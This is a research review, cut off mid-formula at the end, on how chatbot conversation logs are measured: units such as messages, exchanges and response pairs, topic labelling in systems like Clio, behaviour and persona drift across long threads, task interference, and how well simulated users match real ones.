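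Ma and colleagues compare topic shares in their Australian conversations with OpenAI's figures, which come from labels on individual messages. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and health advice, made up 14.7% of the Australian conversations and 28.8% of OpenAI's global sample. Some of that gap could come from the difference in units, since tutoring and health advice had the longest conversations in the Australian data. If guidance conversations averaged three turns and all others two, guidance would make up 20.5% of the Australian turns, closing about two-fifths of the gap. Ma and colleagues warn that the comparison is only descriptive, because the two sources also differ in their users, dates and methods.

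### Two medians for WildChat

Two papers from 2026 give different lengths for WildChat's conversations because they count different things in different sets of threads. In *ThoughtTrace*, Jin and colleagues report a median of two turns, with two-turn conversations making up more than 60% of the data. Biswas and Lin also report a median of two, but they count response pairs rather than turns.

*ThoughtTrace* counts each message as a turn. Its plot of message length by position puts users at the odd positions and the chatbot at the even ones. The dataset's totals confirm this. Each of the 2,155 conversations has one opening request, and these requests make up 25.2% of user messages, so users sent about 8,550 messages, or about half of the 17,058 turns. A two-turn conversation is therefore one exchange, which is the median length in WildChat.

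Biswas and Lin count response pairs, each consisting of a reply and the follow-up to it. Threads with one exchange have no pairs and are excluded, while a thread with three exchanges has two pairs. Their median of two pairs therefore means a median of three exchanges among threads with more than one. They also used a later release of WildChat and kept only English conversations from the United States.

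The same set of threads can have a median length of two messages and, among threads that continue past the first exchange, a median of two response pairs. Suppose six of ten threads have one exchange each and the other four have two, three, three and eight. The median thread has two messages, and 60% of threads have exactly two. The four longer threads have one, two, two and seven pairs of consecutive responses, so their median is two pairs.

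| Unit | Thread with 1 exchange | Thread with 3 exchanges | Thread with 60 exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | 2 | 6 | 120 |
| Exchanges | 1 | 3 | 60 |
| Response pairs | 0 (left out) | 2 | 59 |

Response pairs are a poor unit for measuring how long people usually talk to a chatbot because they leave out everyone who asked one question and stopped.

### Why ThoughtTrace's conversations are longer

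Jin and colleagues describe *ThoughtTrace* as capturing "long-horizon" conversations. Its median conversation has eight messages, or four exchanges, compared with two messages, or one exchange, in WildChat. Leaving out WildChat's one-exchange threads, as Biswas and Lin do, raises its median to three exchanges, so much of the difference comes from WildChat users who asked a single question.

How Jin and colleagues recruited people probably explains much of the rest. WildChat's users came to the site with whatever they wanted to ask, while the *ThoughtTrace* participants were recruited through Prolific and each given two ten-minute tasks. The instructions suggested activities such as planning, problem-solving and brainstorming, which invite more back-and-forth than a quick factual question. The tutorial's example was planning a trip and ending with a complete itinerary. The platform also rejected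 a few participants who finished unusually quickly.

Other parts of the design would have shortened conversations. Participants had to explain why they sent each message and how they felt about each reply, which used up time, and the site stopped accepting messages after ten minutes. The time limit may be why the data have no long tail. The mean is 7.9 messages, almost the same as the median. In WildChat, the median is one exchange, but a few very long conversations raise the mean to about 2.6.

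Recruitment could also have affected what people talked about. Travel is one of nine subtopics that each exceed 5% of the dataset, and the trip in the tutorial may have given some participants the idea. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people who know they will have to explain themselves may adopt clearer intentions than usual. That would tend to reduce topic shifts. *ThoughtTrace* is valuable for its record of what users were thinking, but its conversation lengths come from people completing a timed task.

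### One label for a thread with several topics

After choosing a unit, researchers usually label each one with a topic. A single label suits a thread that stays on one subject. To see how it affects threads that cover several, suppose that 60 of the short threads in the invented log are about writing and 30 are about code. Each long thread opens with a question about writing and covers 12 topics, three on writing, four on code and five on health.

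| What gets a label | Writing | Code | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each thread, from its first message | 70% | 30% | 0% |
| Each thread, by its most common subject | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Each topic segment | 43% | 33% | 24% |
| Each exchange | 35% | 33% | 32% |

Depending on the unit of analysis, health is either absent or almost a third of all use, even though each label correctly describes its text. The share of code barely changes, so a researcher who checked only that category might conclude that the choice of unit made no difference.

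Jin and colleagues label every topic in a thread, which avoids having to pick one. But this method would count health once in each long thread, whether the person asked about it in one exchange or 25. Health would make up ten of the 120 labels, or 8%.

Schneider and colleagues sorted LMSYS-Chat-1M conversations into 150 groups based on the first 512 characters of the first message, then combined the groups into broader categories such as coding and content creation. If a user's first message was a pasted cover letter followed by a request for a spelling check, the request would probably have fallen outside the limit. The study then tracked how users' language changed during a conversation, but the category still came from the first message, so a thread that opened with code and moved to recipes stayed in the coding category throughout.

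They also dropped everything after the tenth turn, about 5% of the total, because so few conversations went further that the results became noisy. The same rule can remove a much larger share of a log with more long threads. In the invented log, dropping everything after the tenth exchange would remove 64% of the exchanges.

Biswas and Lin labeled each conversation's topic from its first message because they wanted to know what makes users question a chatbot's answer. A label based on the whole conversation might be influenced by the questioning itself, whereas the first message comes before any questioning. They applied the label to every later exchange in the thread and acknowledged that it could miss changes of topic.

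In the invented log, a label carried forward in this way would be wrong for 45 of the 60 exchanges in each long thread. These mislabeled exchanges make up 58% of the log, although they come from only 10% of threads. The same problem could affect a comparison by Biswas and Lin, who found that, among conversations with at least five relevant user replies, heavy questioning was more common in those that opened with technical help (14.0%) than in those that opened with writing (5.2%). Even at the Bing Chat switch rate of 8.6%, at least 36% of threads with five follow-ups would contain a topic shift. If people moved to unrelated subjects, the mixing would usually make the two groups look more alike, so the real difference between technical help and writing may be larger.

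Ma and colleagues instead gave each conversation one dominant label. They note that some conversations contain several goals, which a single label may simplify. In the invented log, health does appear under this rule, but its share of conversations is less than a third of its share of exchanges.

### Clio and the Anthropic Economic Index

Anthropic also labels whole conversations in its studies of how people use Claude. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system behind the early studies. Claude first reads each conversation and answers a set question, such as "What task is the model being asked to perform in this conversation?" The answer can have at most two sentences, and the system starts it with "The task is to". A second program converts each answer into numbers that represent its meaning and groups conversations with similar answers. Claude then names the groups and sorts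 them into broader ones.

Each conversation therefore ends up in one group. If Claude summarised Marta's first thread as a request for help with a cover letter, the summary would omit the tasks about the oven, the spreadsheet and the landlord. If the summary covered all four tasks, the thread might join a vague group of miscellaneous requests or the nearest specific group. Tamkin and colleagues say the grouping can work badly for conversations that don't fit neatly into one category.

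They tested the system on 19,476 artificial conversations, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. But they had generated each one from a single category, so the result provides little evidence about threads like Marta's.

Tamkin and colleagues give privacy and scale as their main reasons for using automatic summaries. People tell chatbots sensitive things, and nobody could read the millions of messages that arrive each day. The whole conversation is a convenient unit for both purposes. A short summary can leave out personal details, and about 1.5% of the summaries contained private information, compared with about 10% of raw conversations. Their system, Clio, then discards any group with too few conversations or accounts. Those minimums would be harder to meet if each conversation were split into many specific requests. Writing one summary per conversation also keeps costs low,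 at an estimated $48.81 for a run on 100,000 conversations.

Clio's sampling can also introduce length bias. For its main survey of a million conversations, the team sampled conversations directly, so each had the same chance of being selected. For the comparison of languages, it sampled individual replies and then kept one entry per conversation. Tamkin and colleagues point out that this gives longer conversations more weight.

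How much more depends on the share of replies drawn. If the chance of drawing any given reply is q, then

chance that a thread of t exchanges is included = 1 − (1 − q)ᵗ

With a 1% sample of the invented log, the long threads would make up about 72% of the conversations selected. With a 10% sample, they would make up about 37%, because many draws would come from the same long thread, which is counted only once. Anyone who knows q and the length of each thread can correct for this by weighting each conversation by one divided by its chance of inclusion.

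Clio supplied the data for the first report in the Anthropic Economic Index, a series about AI and work. In *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) matched each of a million conversations to the closest of nearly 20,000 work tasks in a US government database. They report very similar results when they allowed a conversation to match more than one task, and similar results when they analysed accounts instead of conversations.

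These checks make it less likely that single labels badly distorted the overall picture. Several database entries can describe the same request, so a conversation with two matches doesn't necessarily contain two topics. The checks don't rule out a problem with rarer tasks, though, because Handa and colleagues counted a task as one that people do with Claude only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from five accounts. Under single labels, a task that people mostly raise as a side question could fall short of that threshold however often they ask about it. The report's estimate that about 36% of occupations use AI for at least a quarter of their tasks could therefore be too low.

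Later reports include more information about each conversation. The January 2026 report is based on Claude's answers to specific questions about anonymised transcripts (Anthropic, 2026). One question was whether a conversation handled multiple tasks, according to Business Data Solutions' summary of the report, *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). The answers would show how many conversations a single task label misdescribes, but not how many exchanges each task took.

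In its June report, Anthropic (2026) labels each conversation by its main output, such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. If someone asks for a report and then a recipe, only one can be the main output. This could affect the finding that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. If people ask personal questions inside their work threads during the week, the labels would undercount weekday personal use.

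The same report also shows why the number of exchanges is becoming a weaker measure of the work in a conversation. When the output is a blog post or article, the median conversation in Claude's chat product or Cowork has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has a single user prompt. Anthropic says that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because Claude does more of the work by itself in long tasks.

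Conversation-level systems could still measure topic shifts without publishing any text. A newer one, Anthropic Insights, lets outside researchers ask their own questions about a sample of conversations. Anthropic says the system can count, for example, how many times Claude corrects itself. A researcher could ask for a count of topic shifts in the same way, and the system can already count the user's messages. The researcher could then calculate a switch rate from the number of shifts, messages and conversations, subject to the usual errors in detecting shifts.

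### What each rule distorts

The table compares each rule with the full log, measuring length against whole threads, topic mix against topic segments, and the switch count against shifts within threads.

| Rule | Length | Topic mix | Switch count | Can a researcher correct it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole thread with one main label | Correct | Side topics disappear | Zero from the labels alone | Yes, by relabelling the text |
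| First message's label applied to the whole thread | Correct | Too many opening topics | Zero from the labels alone | Yes, by relabelling the text |
| Thread cut every ten exchanges | Too short | Depends on how the pieces are labelled | Too low when cuts fall on shifts | Yes, if every piece survives with its thread ID |
| First ten exchanges only | Too short | Late topics are missing | Too low | Only with the original log |
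| First exchange only | Always one | Opening topics only | Always zero | Only with the original log |
| Topic segments | Too short for threads | Correct if the detector is | Too high or too low, depending on the detector | The total, but not each segment |
| Response pairs | Too long on average if one-exchange threads drop out | One-off questions are missing | Correct | Yes, with the number and topics of the missing threads |
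| Threads found by sampling exchanges | Too long | Favours the topics of long threads | Too many shifts per thread | Yes, by weighting for length |

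## Task switches and the measurement of behaviour drift over a long thread

Behaviour drift is a change in a model's tone, persona or reliability as a thread grows. A chatbot might become chattier, start to speak as a different character, or make more mistakes. Researchers often look for drift by plotting a behaviour against the exchange number. The argument from such a plot runs as follows:

1. At each exchange number, researchers average the behaviour over all the threads that got that far.
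2. The average at exchange 40 differs from the average at exchange 2.
3. Replies at exchange 40 differ from replies at exchange 2 only in how much conversation came before them.
4. So a longer conversation changes the behaviour.

Steps 1 and 2 are measurements, but step 3 is an assumption that real logs rarely satisfy. Most threads end long before exchange 40, and the ones that continue may be unusual from the start. People may ask for different things late in a thread than they do early on. Switching tasks may itself change how the model behaves, or undo earlier drift.

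### A slope without drift

Suppose a chatbot is informal in 10% of its replies about code and 50% of its replies to personal questions, however long the thread. In an invented log of 1,000 threads, the chatbot could still appear to grow more informal.

| Exchange | Threads still going | About code | Personal | Informal replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 80% | 20% | 18% |
| 20 | 300 | 50% | 50% | 30% |
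| 40 | 100 | 20% | 80% | 42% |

The last column is a weighted average:

average at exchange n = Σ (share of task k at exchange n × behaviour in task k)

It moves whenever the shares move, even if the behaviour in every task stays fixed.

The shares change because many people with coding questions leave early and some of those who stay switch from code to personal matters. Following only the 100 threads that reach exchange 40 removes the effect of people leaving. If 60 of those threads were about code at exchange 2, the average across all 100 would still rise from 26% to 42%, entirely because of task switches. Weighting code and personal questions equally at every position gives a constant 30%, which correctly shows no drift.

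A changing task mix can also hide real drift. Suppose that between exchanges 2 and 40, a model's accuracy falls from 70% to 65% on code and from 95% to 90% on personal questions. With the task shares in the table, its average accuracy would rise from 75% to 85%.

Real data can produce this kind of reversal. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) edited a model's earlier replies and measured how much each edit changed the model's internal state later in the conversation. When all tasks were pooled, edits that improved the final answer seemed to change the internal state less than edits that didn't affect the answer. When each task was weighted equally, the helpful edits changed it more.

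### Persona and the kind of conversation

The subject of a conversation strongly affects the persona a model presents. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models play up to 275 characters and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes as it writes. The difference between the average activations for the usual assistant and for the characters gave a scale of how assistant-like any reply is. Other language models then played users in four kinds of conversation, with 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long.

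The models stayed close to their usual persona in conversations about coding or writing, but moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. A log in which people begin with code and later confide in the chatbot could therefore show persona drift even if conversation length had no effect.

The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the scale, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message and not on its previous position. But the simulated users wrote each message in response to the conversation so far, so this analysis can't rule out an effect of the history. Each plotted average also includes only the conversations that reached that turn, so averages for late turns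 may come from as few as ten conversations.

Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Personas?*, tested the effect of length more directly. They told seven models to play fictional characters such as HAL 9000 and built conversations of over 100 exchanges, longer than 99.99% of those in WildChat. They asked the same test questions at ten points from the start to the end of each conversation, so a changing mix of tasks can't explain the results.

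As the conversation got longer, the models became less faithful to their assigned characters and more like the same models with no character assigned. This happened both in interviews about the character and in conversations of practical requests, such as for a trip plan or a shortbread recipe. Answers to a personality questionnaire drifted further in the practical conversations than in the interviews, but answers to questions about the character's life got worse at a similar pace in both kinds of conversation.

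This is good evidence that a long history can weaken an assigned persona. It doesn't show how much of the effect comes from task switching, because almost every practical request was a new task, so the number of switches grew with the length of the thread. The interviews involved less switching, but they also kept reminding the model of its persona.

### What a switch does to the next reply

Task interference is a loss of performance caused by earlier exchanges about a different task. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues first formally studied it in *LLM Task Interference* (2024). Models answered the same final question after exchanges on the same task, after exchanges on another task, or with no history. The table shows how accuracy on algebra questions changed compared with no history.

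| Six earlier exchanges | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other algebra questions | +16.2% | +0.3% | −1.4% | +32.9% |
| News summaries | −10.4% | −7.6% | −19.3% | −22.6% |
| Judging film reviews | +1.8% | −9.2% | −13.1% | +12.2% |

A history of news summaries lowered every model's average, while a history of film reviews raised it for two models and lowered it for two. Some of these figures are very uncertain. GPT-3.5's drop after news summaries, for example, was smaller than its margin of error. When the final task was judging a film review, most histories changed accuracy by less than 4%. These are old models, and the results don't give a general estimate of how much switching tasks lowers performance that a researcher could subtract from the drift measured in a log.

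In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) object to using no history as the baseline, because adding a history changes the length of the input as well as the task. They compare a history from a different task with one from the same task, using the same number of examples in each. The choice of baseline can reverse a result. After film reviews, Mistral did 12% better on algebra than with no history, but about 16% worse than after other algebra questions.

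The same-task baseline also has a drawback. Its earlier questions came with correct answers, so the model could use them as worked examples. A lower score after a switch may only mean that the model had no examples of the new task, not that the earlier task confused it.

Using this baseline, Kawarada and colleagues found that the effect of a switch depends on its direction. After five text-only examples, GPT-4.1 mini scored 35% lower on image tasks than after five examples of the same image task. The loss from switching from images to text was only 4.5%. If people tend to start with text and upload pictures later, a log could show a decline that depends on the order of the tasks.

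A switch may also weaken a habit. Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Old Habits Die Hard*, studied refusals, deference to the user's opinion, and false statements. They measured how strongly each behaviour persisted from one exchange to the next:

persistence = P(present next, given present now) + P(absent next, given absent now)

A persistence of 1 means that the last exchange doesn't help predict the next. In three open models, persistence averaged about 1.58 for refusals and 1.12 for false statements when consecutive questions were similar. Shuffling the questions so that the topic kept changing largely removed this carry-over.

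Similar questions tend to get similar answers anyway, so this result may not mean that changing the subject resets the model's behaviour. A model that refuses one question about weapons would probably refuse the next one in a fresh thread. Simhi and colleagues checked for this effect by comparing one model's answers to the same question after different earlier behaviour. Persistence was 1.17 and 1.05 for the two collections of refusal questions, compared with 1.57 and 1.59 in the main test. The comparison is rough because the check used fewer questions, but much of the apparent carry-over may have come from the similarity of the questions.

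### Six changes of intent

Tack and colleagues tested newer models on conversations in which the user keeps changing the request. They took problems from existing benchmarks, made each one the user's final request, and had a language model invent earlier tasks and details that could lead up to it. Since the correct final answer was already known, the benchmark's own checker could score the tested model's answer.

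The full test had seven user messages with six changes: two newly revealed details, two revised details and two task switches. GPT-5.5's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. The researchers also tested each kind of change separately, using three user messages. The table gives GPT-5.5's accuracy as a percentage.

| Conversation | Maths (GSM8K) | Database queries (BIRD-SQL) | Search (BrowseComp+) | Software fixes (SWE-Bench Verified) |
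|---|---|---|---|---|
| One complete message | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Two task switches | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All six changes | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

On maths, two switches lowered scores by 11.5 percentage points, while two reveals or revisions lowered them by three or less. The conversations had the same number of user messages, so message count can't explain the difference. Switches also lowered scores the most on database queries. On search, however, reveals were by far the most harmful, which contradicts the paper's description of switches as consistently the hardest change.

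More messages didn't always mean lower accuracy either. GPT-5.5 did better on database queries after all six changes than after two switches alone. The difference was six problems out of 100, so it could be due to chance.

Some of the most dramatic results come from the limits of the test. GPT-5.1 fell from 72% to 0% on software fixes because it often used up the 100 tool calls allowed after each user message. DeepSeek V3.2, with a limit of 200, stayed at 76%. GPT-5.1 might have done much better with a higher limit, so its drop doesn't necessarily show a collapse in reliability.

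After one of these switches, the new task still depends on details from earlier tasks, which the user doesn't repeat. A wrong answer may therefore mean that the model failed to find something it needed in the history, rather than that the old task interfered with the new one. Restating the user's full current request at every message raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on database queries after switches from 65% to 75%, recovering two-thirds of the loss.

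### Decline within one task

Models can also get worse over a conversation when the task stays the same. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split single instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per message. Performance fell by 39% on average across 15 models and six kinds of task. Putting all the pieces into one message preserved about 95% of the original performance, so the splitting itself did little harm.

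Laban and colleagues found that models often guessed at missing details, answered too early, and then relied on their wrong answers. A longer conversation gives a model more opportunities to do this. The models also became much less consistent, which the average does not show. The gap between a model's best and worst attempts at the same problem more than doubled.

But the decline didn't grow with the number of messages. In a smaller test with two models, spreading an instruction over two messages lowered performance about as much as spreading it over eight. And when the user asked for a translation two sentences at a time, performance didn't fall. Each new pair of sentences added to the translation without changing what came before, whereas a new condition in a maths problem can change the whole answer.

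Li and colleagues repeated the main test with five models, including newer ones. Scores fell by 0.137 to 0.224 on a scale from 0 to 1, with the smallest drops in the two newest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5. In a subset of 264 conversations, the researchers then replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged" and had it write the final answer again. This raised the average score by 0.069. The gain was almost the same, 0.068, when they repeated the word to match the length of each original reply, so the shorter history can't explain it.

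Where answers were simply right or wrong, the replacement corrected 51% of the failures but turned 15% of the successes into failures. Across all 2,973 conversations, the average gain was 0.027, much smaller than the original decline. This is probably partly because deleting every reply also removes useful work, and scores on coding tasks fell by 0.133.

A model's earlier replies can also affect its style. When Huang and colleagues replaced each earlier reply in real threads with a one-sentence summary, new replies were about 25% shorter. Summaries change both the content and the amount of text, so this result doesn't show how much each contributed. Still, researchers who use reply length to measure tone should expect it to depend on what the model has already written.

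Other evidence suggests that earlier exchanges can affect a model's behaviour without causing a steady decline. Temkit (2026), in *AMEL*, had 12 models give yes-or-no verdicts on code, comments and meals after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier ones. When most of the earlier verdicts went one way, the share of "no" answers shifted by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty. *Drift No More?* (2025) also reports that models' divergence from a reference model levels off. In such cases, comparing exchange 51 with exchange 1 would show drift, but comparing it with exchange 6 would show almost none.

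### Separating length from switching

A researcher with a log can record two positions for each reply. Let s be the number of exchanges before the current topic segment, and w the number of earlier exchanges within it. Together they make up the history so far. A simple model is then

behaviour = thread's usual level + task effect + a × s + b × w

The values of a and b distinguish several explanations.

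| Explanation | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Only the task matters | 0 | 0 |
| Only the total number of exchanges matters | Same as b | Same as a |
| Drift builds up within a task, and a switch resets it | 0 | Not 0 |
| Only material from earlier segments matters | Not 0 | 0 |

When Marta asks for a politer note to her landlord at exchange 8, six exchanges came before the switch to this task (s = 6) and one has followed it (w = 1). Suppose each earlier exchange adds one point of drift. If only total length matters, the drift should be seven points, but if switches reset it, the drift should be one point. Both explanations predict seven points at the eighth exchange of a thread that stays on one task, so such threads can't distinguish between them, however many a log contains. An extra term for the first exchange after a switch would show whether the switch causes a brief disruption.

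Including each thread's usual level compares the thread with itself, which removes lasting differences between people who write short threads and people who write long ones. It doesn't correct for people leaving because of the behaviour itself. If users quit when a chatbot becomes too chatty, its tone will look stable in the threads that remain. The analysis also depends on placing topic shifts correctly, and the count s may include exchanges that the product had already dropped from the model input.

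An experiment can avoid these problems by giving the same model the same final request after different histories. Each comparison should change one thing.

| Histories to compare | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|
| 5 and 40 exchanges on one unrelated task | Length |
| 40 exchanges on one unrelated task, and 40 spread over ten | Number of switches |
| 40 exchanges on the same task, and 40 on an unrelated one | Relevance of the history, including help from worked examples |
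| 40 exchanges with the original replies, and 40 with neutral text of equal length | Content of the model's own replies |
| No history and 5 unrelated exchanges | Effect of having any history at all |

Histories with the same number of exchanges should also have about the same number of tokens, since ten pages of code contain far more text than ten short jokes. The final request has to make sense by itself, or the model can't answer it fairly without the history. Marta's request for "a politer version" would need to include the full text of her note.

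## Matching simulated users' task switching to real logs

Comparing a model's behaviour after different conversation histories takes thousands of long conversations, which are slow and expensive to collect from people. Researchers therefore often use a user simulator, a language model that plays the user and talks to the chatbot being tested. Most current simulators work from a single goal, so they are of little use for testing how a chatbot responds when people change the subject.

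### How a simulator works

The simplest simulator is an ordinary chatbot model told to act as a user. In *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) gave models a role and a goal, such as writing a résumé for an accounts assistant job. They also told the models that people make typos, dislike typing and rarely explain everything at the start. After each chatbot reply, the simulator receives the same goal and the conversation so far, and writes the next user message.

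Other simulators learn from real users' messages. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) used WildChat to train a model called UserLM to write the user's next message instead of the chatbot's reply. Each training conversation came with a short GPT-4o summary of what the user wanted. A thread of K exchanges gives K + 1 training examples, one for each user message and one for the decision to stop. Marta's first thread would give nine, all with the same summary.

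Both designs keep the same goal for the whole conversation. A prompted model whose goal is to write a cover letter is given nothing that would lead it to ask about an oven, and it should stop when the letter is finished. A trained model may switch topics more often, because its training threads include messages that the summaries leave out. If Marta's summary mentioned only the letter, her fourth message would still train the model to ask for 350°F in Celsius. But the person running the simulation can't control how often the model switches topics this way.

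### How single-task assumptions enter

Some researchers remove topic shifts when they choose the real conversations. Liu and colleagues built the evaluation framework realsim on about 1,000 conversations from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. They kept only conversations with at least four exchanges on one task, and sometimes cropped later exchanges on other topics. If someone planned a trip to New York for four exchanges and changed the subject at the fifth, the researchers kept the first four, which lowers that thread's switch rate from 25% to zero. Marta's first thread wouldn't qualify, because its longest run on one task is three exchanges.

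Topic shifts can also disappear when a model summarises the conversation. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a successor to UserLM on WildChat threads with more than one exchange. Their instructions for writing summaries include a thread with nine messages about the online grocer Ocado and then three more, mostly about Airbnb. The example summary describes a user with various business questions and an interest in both companies. A simulator could cover both, but the summary doesn't show when the user moved from one to the other. In another example, a user planning a cybersecurity workshop suddenly asks for 1% of 40 million, but the summary mentions only the workshop.

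Simulators then score higher for staying with the summary. Naous and colleagues tested UserLM by having a chatbot fail to answer a question and suggest something else. For example, after the user asked who sang "I'm a Nut", the chatbot proposed exploring unusual instruments. UserLM kept to its original question in 94.65% of cases, compared with 70.95% for GPT-4o acting as a user. The test measures how often a simulator resists the chatbot's suggestions, but not whether it changes the subject by itself. The researchers give no figure for people, some of whom might have accepted the chatbot's suggestion.

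Gul and colleagues trained the successor, UserLM-2.0, by rewarding it for covering a list of sub-goals and for sounding like a real user. They added a bonus for stopping once it had covered every sub-goal and a penalty for stopping sooner. The sub-goals had to follow from the summary, so an off-task question, such as what 1% of 40 million is, would not increase the coverage reward. The reward for sounding real might encourage some off-task questions, because the real threads used for comparison include them. But the simulated conversations had at most six user messages, which left little room for such questions.

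The results suggest that this training kept the simulator on task. About 31% of the original UserLM's messages covered none of the sub-goals, compared with 4.3% for UserLM-2.0 and 6.9% for real users. Gul and colleagues treat such messages as going off script. That is reasonable for a test of one task, but some of these messages could be topic shifts that a simulator of ordinary use would need to reproduce.

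### The case for one task

Comparisons are fairer when each thread keeps to one task. Liu and colleagues gave each simulated user the task that a real user had pursued, so differences in tone, length or feedback are more likely to come from the simulator than from the subject. If the real threads also contained questions about unrelated subjects, such as ovens and landlords, it would be harder to tell whether a simulator behaved unrealistically or had fewer subjects to ask about.

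Naous and colleagues compared simulated users on 65 maths and programming problems, where a program can test the chatbot's final answer. GPT-4o solved 74.6% of the problems when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, but 57.4% when UserLM did. The researchers conclude that more realistic simulated users make the task harder.

Part of that drop may simply be due to details the simulator left out. In the maths problems, where every detail was necessary, UserLM revealed only 76.5% of the details, compared with 97.1% for the GPT-4o simulator, and the chatbot's score fell from 85% to 46%. In programming, where the two simulators revealed similar amounts, it fell only from 70% to 63%. Gul and colleagues point out more generally that a simulator's omissions can look like the chatbot's failures, which is a good reason to reward simulators for covering the whole task.

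These tests can't measure how a topic shift affects a chatbot, such as whether the chatbot carries the informal tone of a cover letter into a note to a landlord, or whether it can find the letter again after 12 exchanges about other things. A simulator could also match the cropped conversations perfectly and still behave unlike the people who wrote the originals.

### How simulated users differ from real ones

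Simulators differ from people even within one task. To compare them, Liu and colleagues used total variation distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are:

distance = ½ × Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Here P(x) and Q(x) are the shares of real and simulated cases in category x. Suppose 60% of real threads have one topic segment, 25% have two and 15% have three, while every simulated thread has one. The distance is ½ × (0.40 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.40, so 40% of the simulated threads would have to change category to match the real ones. A distance of 0 means the distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. Liu and colleagues appear to report the distance on a scale of 0 to 100.

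The table shows some of their results. The prompted models played the role of "a human user", and all the simulators talked to GPT-4o mini.

| User | User messages | Words per conversation | Distance in requests | Distance in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 7.0 | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 7.4 | 90 | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.0 | 418 | 28.3 | 45.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.0 | 659 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
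| Gemma 3 | 4.3 | 309 | 23.8 | 27.6 |

The prompted models wrote far more than real users, praised the chatbot more often and included more invented personal details. A chatbot may therefore seem better with these simulators than it would with real users, who give it less information and less encouragement. UserLM came closest to real users on requests and feedback, but it had an advantage because it was trained on WildChat, one of the sources of the real conversations.

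The number of messages is a weaker comparison because Liu and colleagues made every simulator continue to the fourth message and stopped it after the tenth. They also limited UserLM's messages to 25 words, which helps explain its low word count.

In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) found a larger difference in length when they used whole WildChat conversations with more than one exchange. Some of their simulators received a "scenario", a summary of how a real conversation had gone.

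| User | Exchanges | Iterative refinement | Highly detailed requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4.31 | 48.4% | 11.5% |
| Prompted with a scenario | 8.62 | 17.8% | 41.2% |
| Prompted with a scenario and a length limit | 4.45 | 19.5% | 38.2% |
| Trained with a scenario | 7.37 | 28.7% | 24.5% |
| Trained to update its state at each message | 4.78 | 30.2% | 21.1% |
| Trained with no scenario | 3.55 | 32.3% | 11.3% |

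The scenario-prompted simulator's conversations were twice as long as real ones. A length limit corrected the average length but hardly changed how the simulated user behaved. Adding "change the subject three times" to the instructions may similarly correct the number of topic shifts without much changing the simulated user's behavior.

Tennenholtz and colleagues attribute much of the problem to summaries that reveal how the original conversation ended. In her sixth message, Marta asks for a fix because the chatbot's spreadsheet formula produced an error. If a summary lists a formula and then a fix as what she wanted from the start, a simulator may report an error even when a better chatbot provides a formula that works.

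They show the effect with a simple example. A shopping chatbot recommends one of two items, which lead to a purchase 80% and 20% of the time. If the old chatbot recommended each item equally often, half the logged conversations end in a purchase. A simulator that first draws its outcome from those logs will buy half the time, even from a new chatbot that always recommends the better item. Real users would buy from the new chatbot 80% of the time.

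The proposed solutions are to give the simulator only facts that were true before the conversation, or to have it update its mood and immediate goal from what has happened so far. The second approach brought the average length close to the real figure, but the simulator still refined its requests much less often than people did and left fewer tasks unresolved (76.8%, compared with 85.4% for real users).

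### Using real coding sessions as a target

Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, tried to match a test to the order in which real users make requests. They studied 4,782 sessions in which software engineers used an AI coding agent inside JetBrains programming tools. Each session was one conversation with the agent, so it corresponds to a thread. About half had one user message, and 33% had at least three. They used the sessions with at least three as their target.

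Slinko and colleagues used a language model to sort each user message into one of 16 types, such as fixing a bug, planning or explaining code. They then described the sessions with three distributions: how many messages a session had, how common each type was, and how often each type followed another. They call the three distributions together a Task Flow.

Existing tests look very different from the real sessions. In SWE-Bench Pro, a widely used set of programming tasks, each task is a single message, and 93.8% of them ask for a new feature or a bug fix. Those two requests made up less than half of the messages in the real sessions, where people also asked how code worked, requested reviews and told the agent to run commands.

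To bring the test closer to real use, the researchers split each task description into three messages that revealed the requirements gradually. This worked for 700 of the 731 public tasks, and they added one to three questions about the existing code to 255 of those. The final program stayed the same, so they could still check it with the original tests.

They measured the match with a score from 0 to 100:

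score = 100 × (L × T × R)^(1/3)

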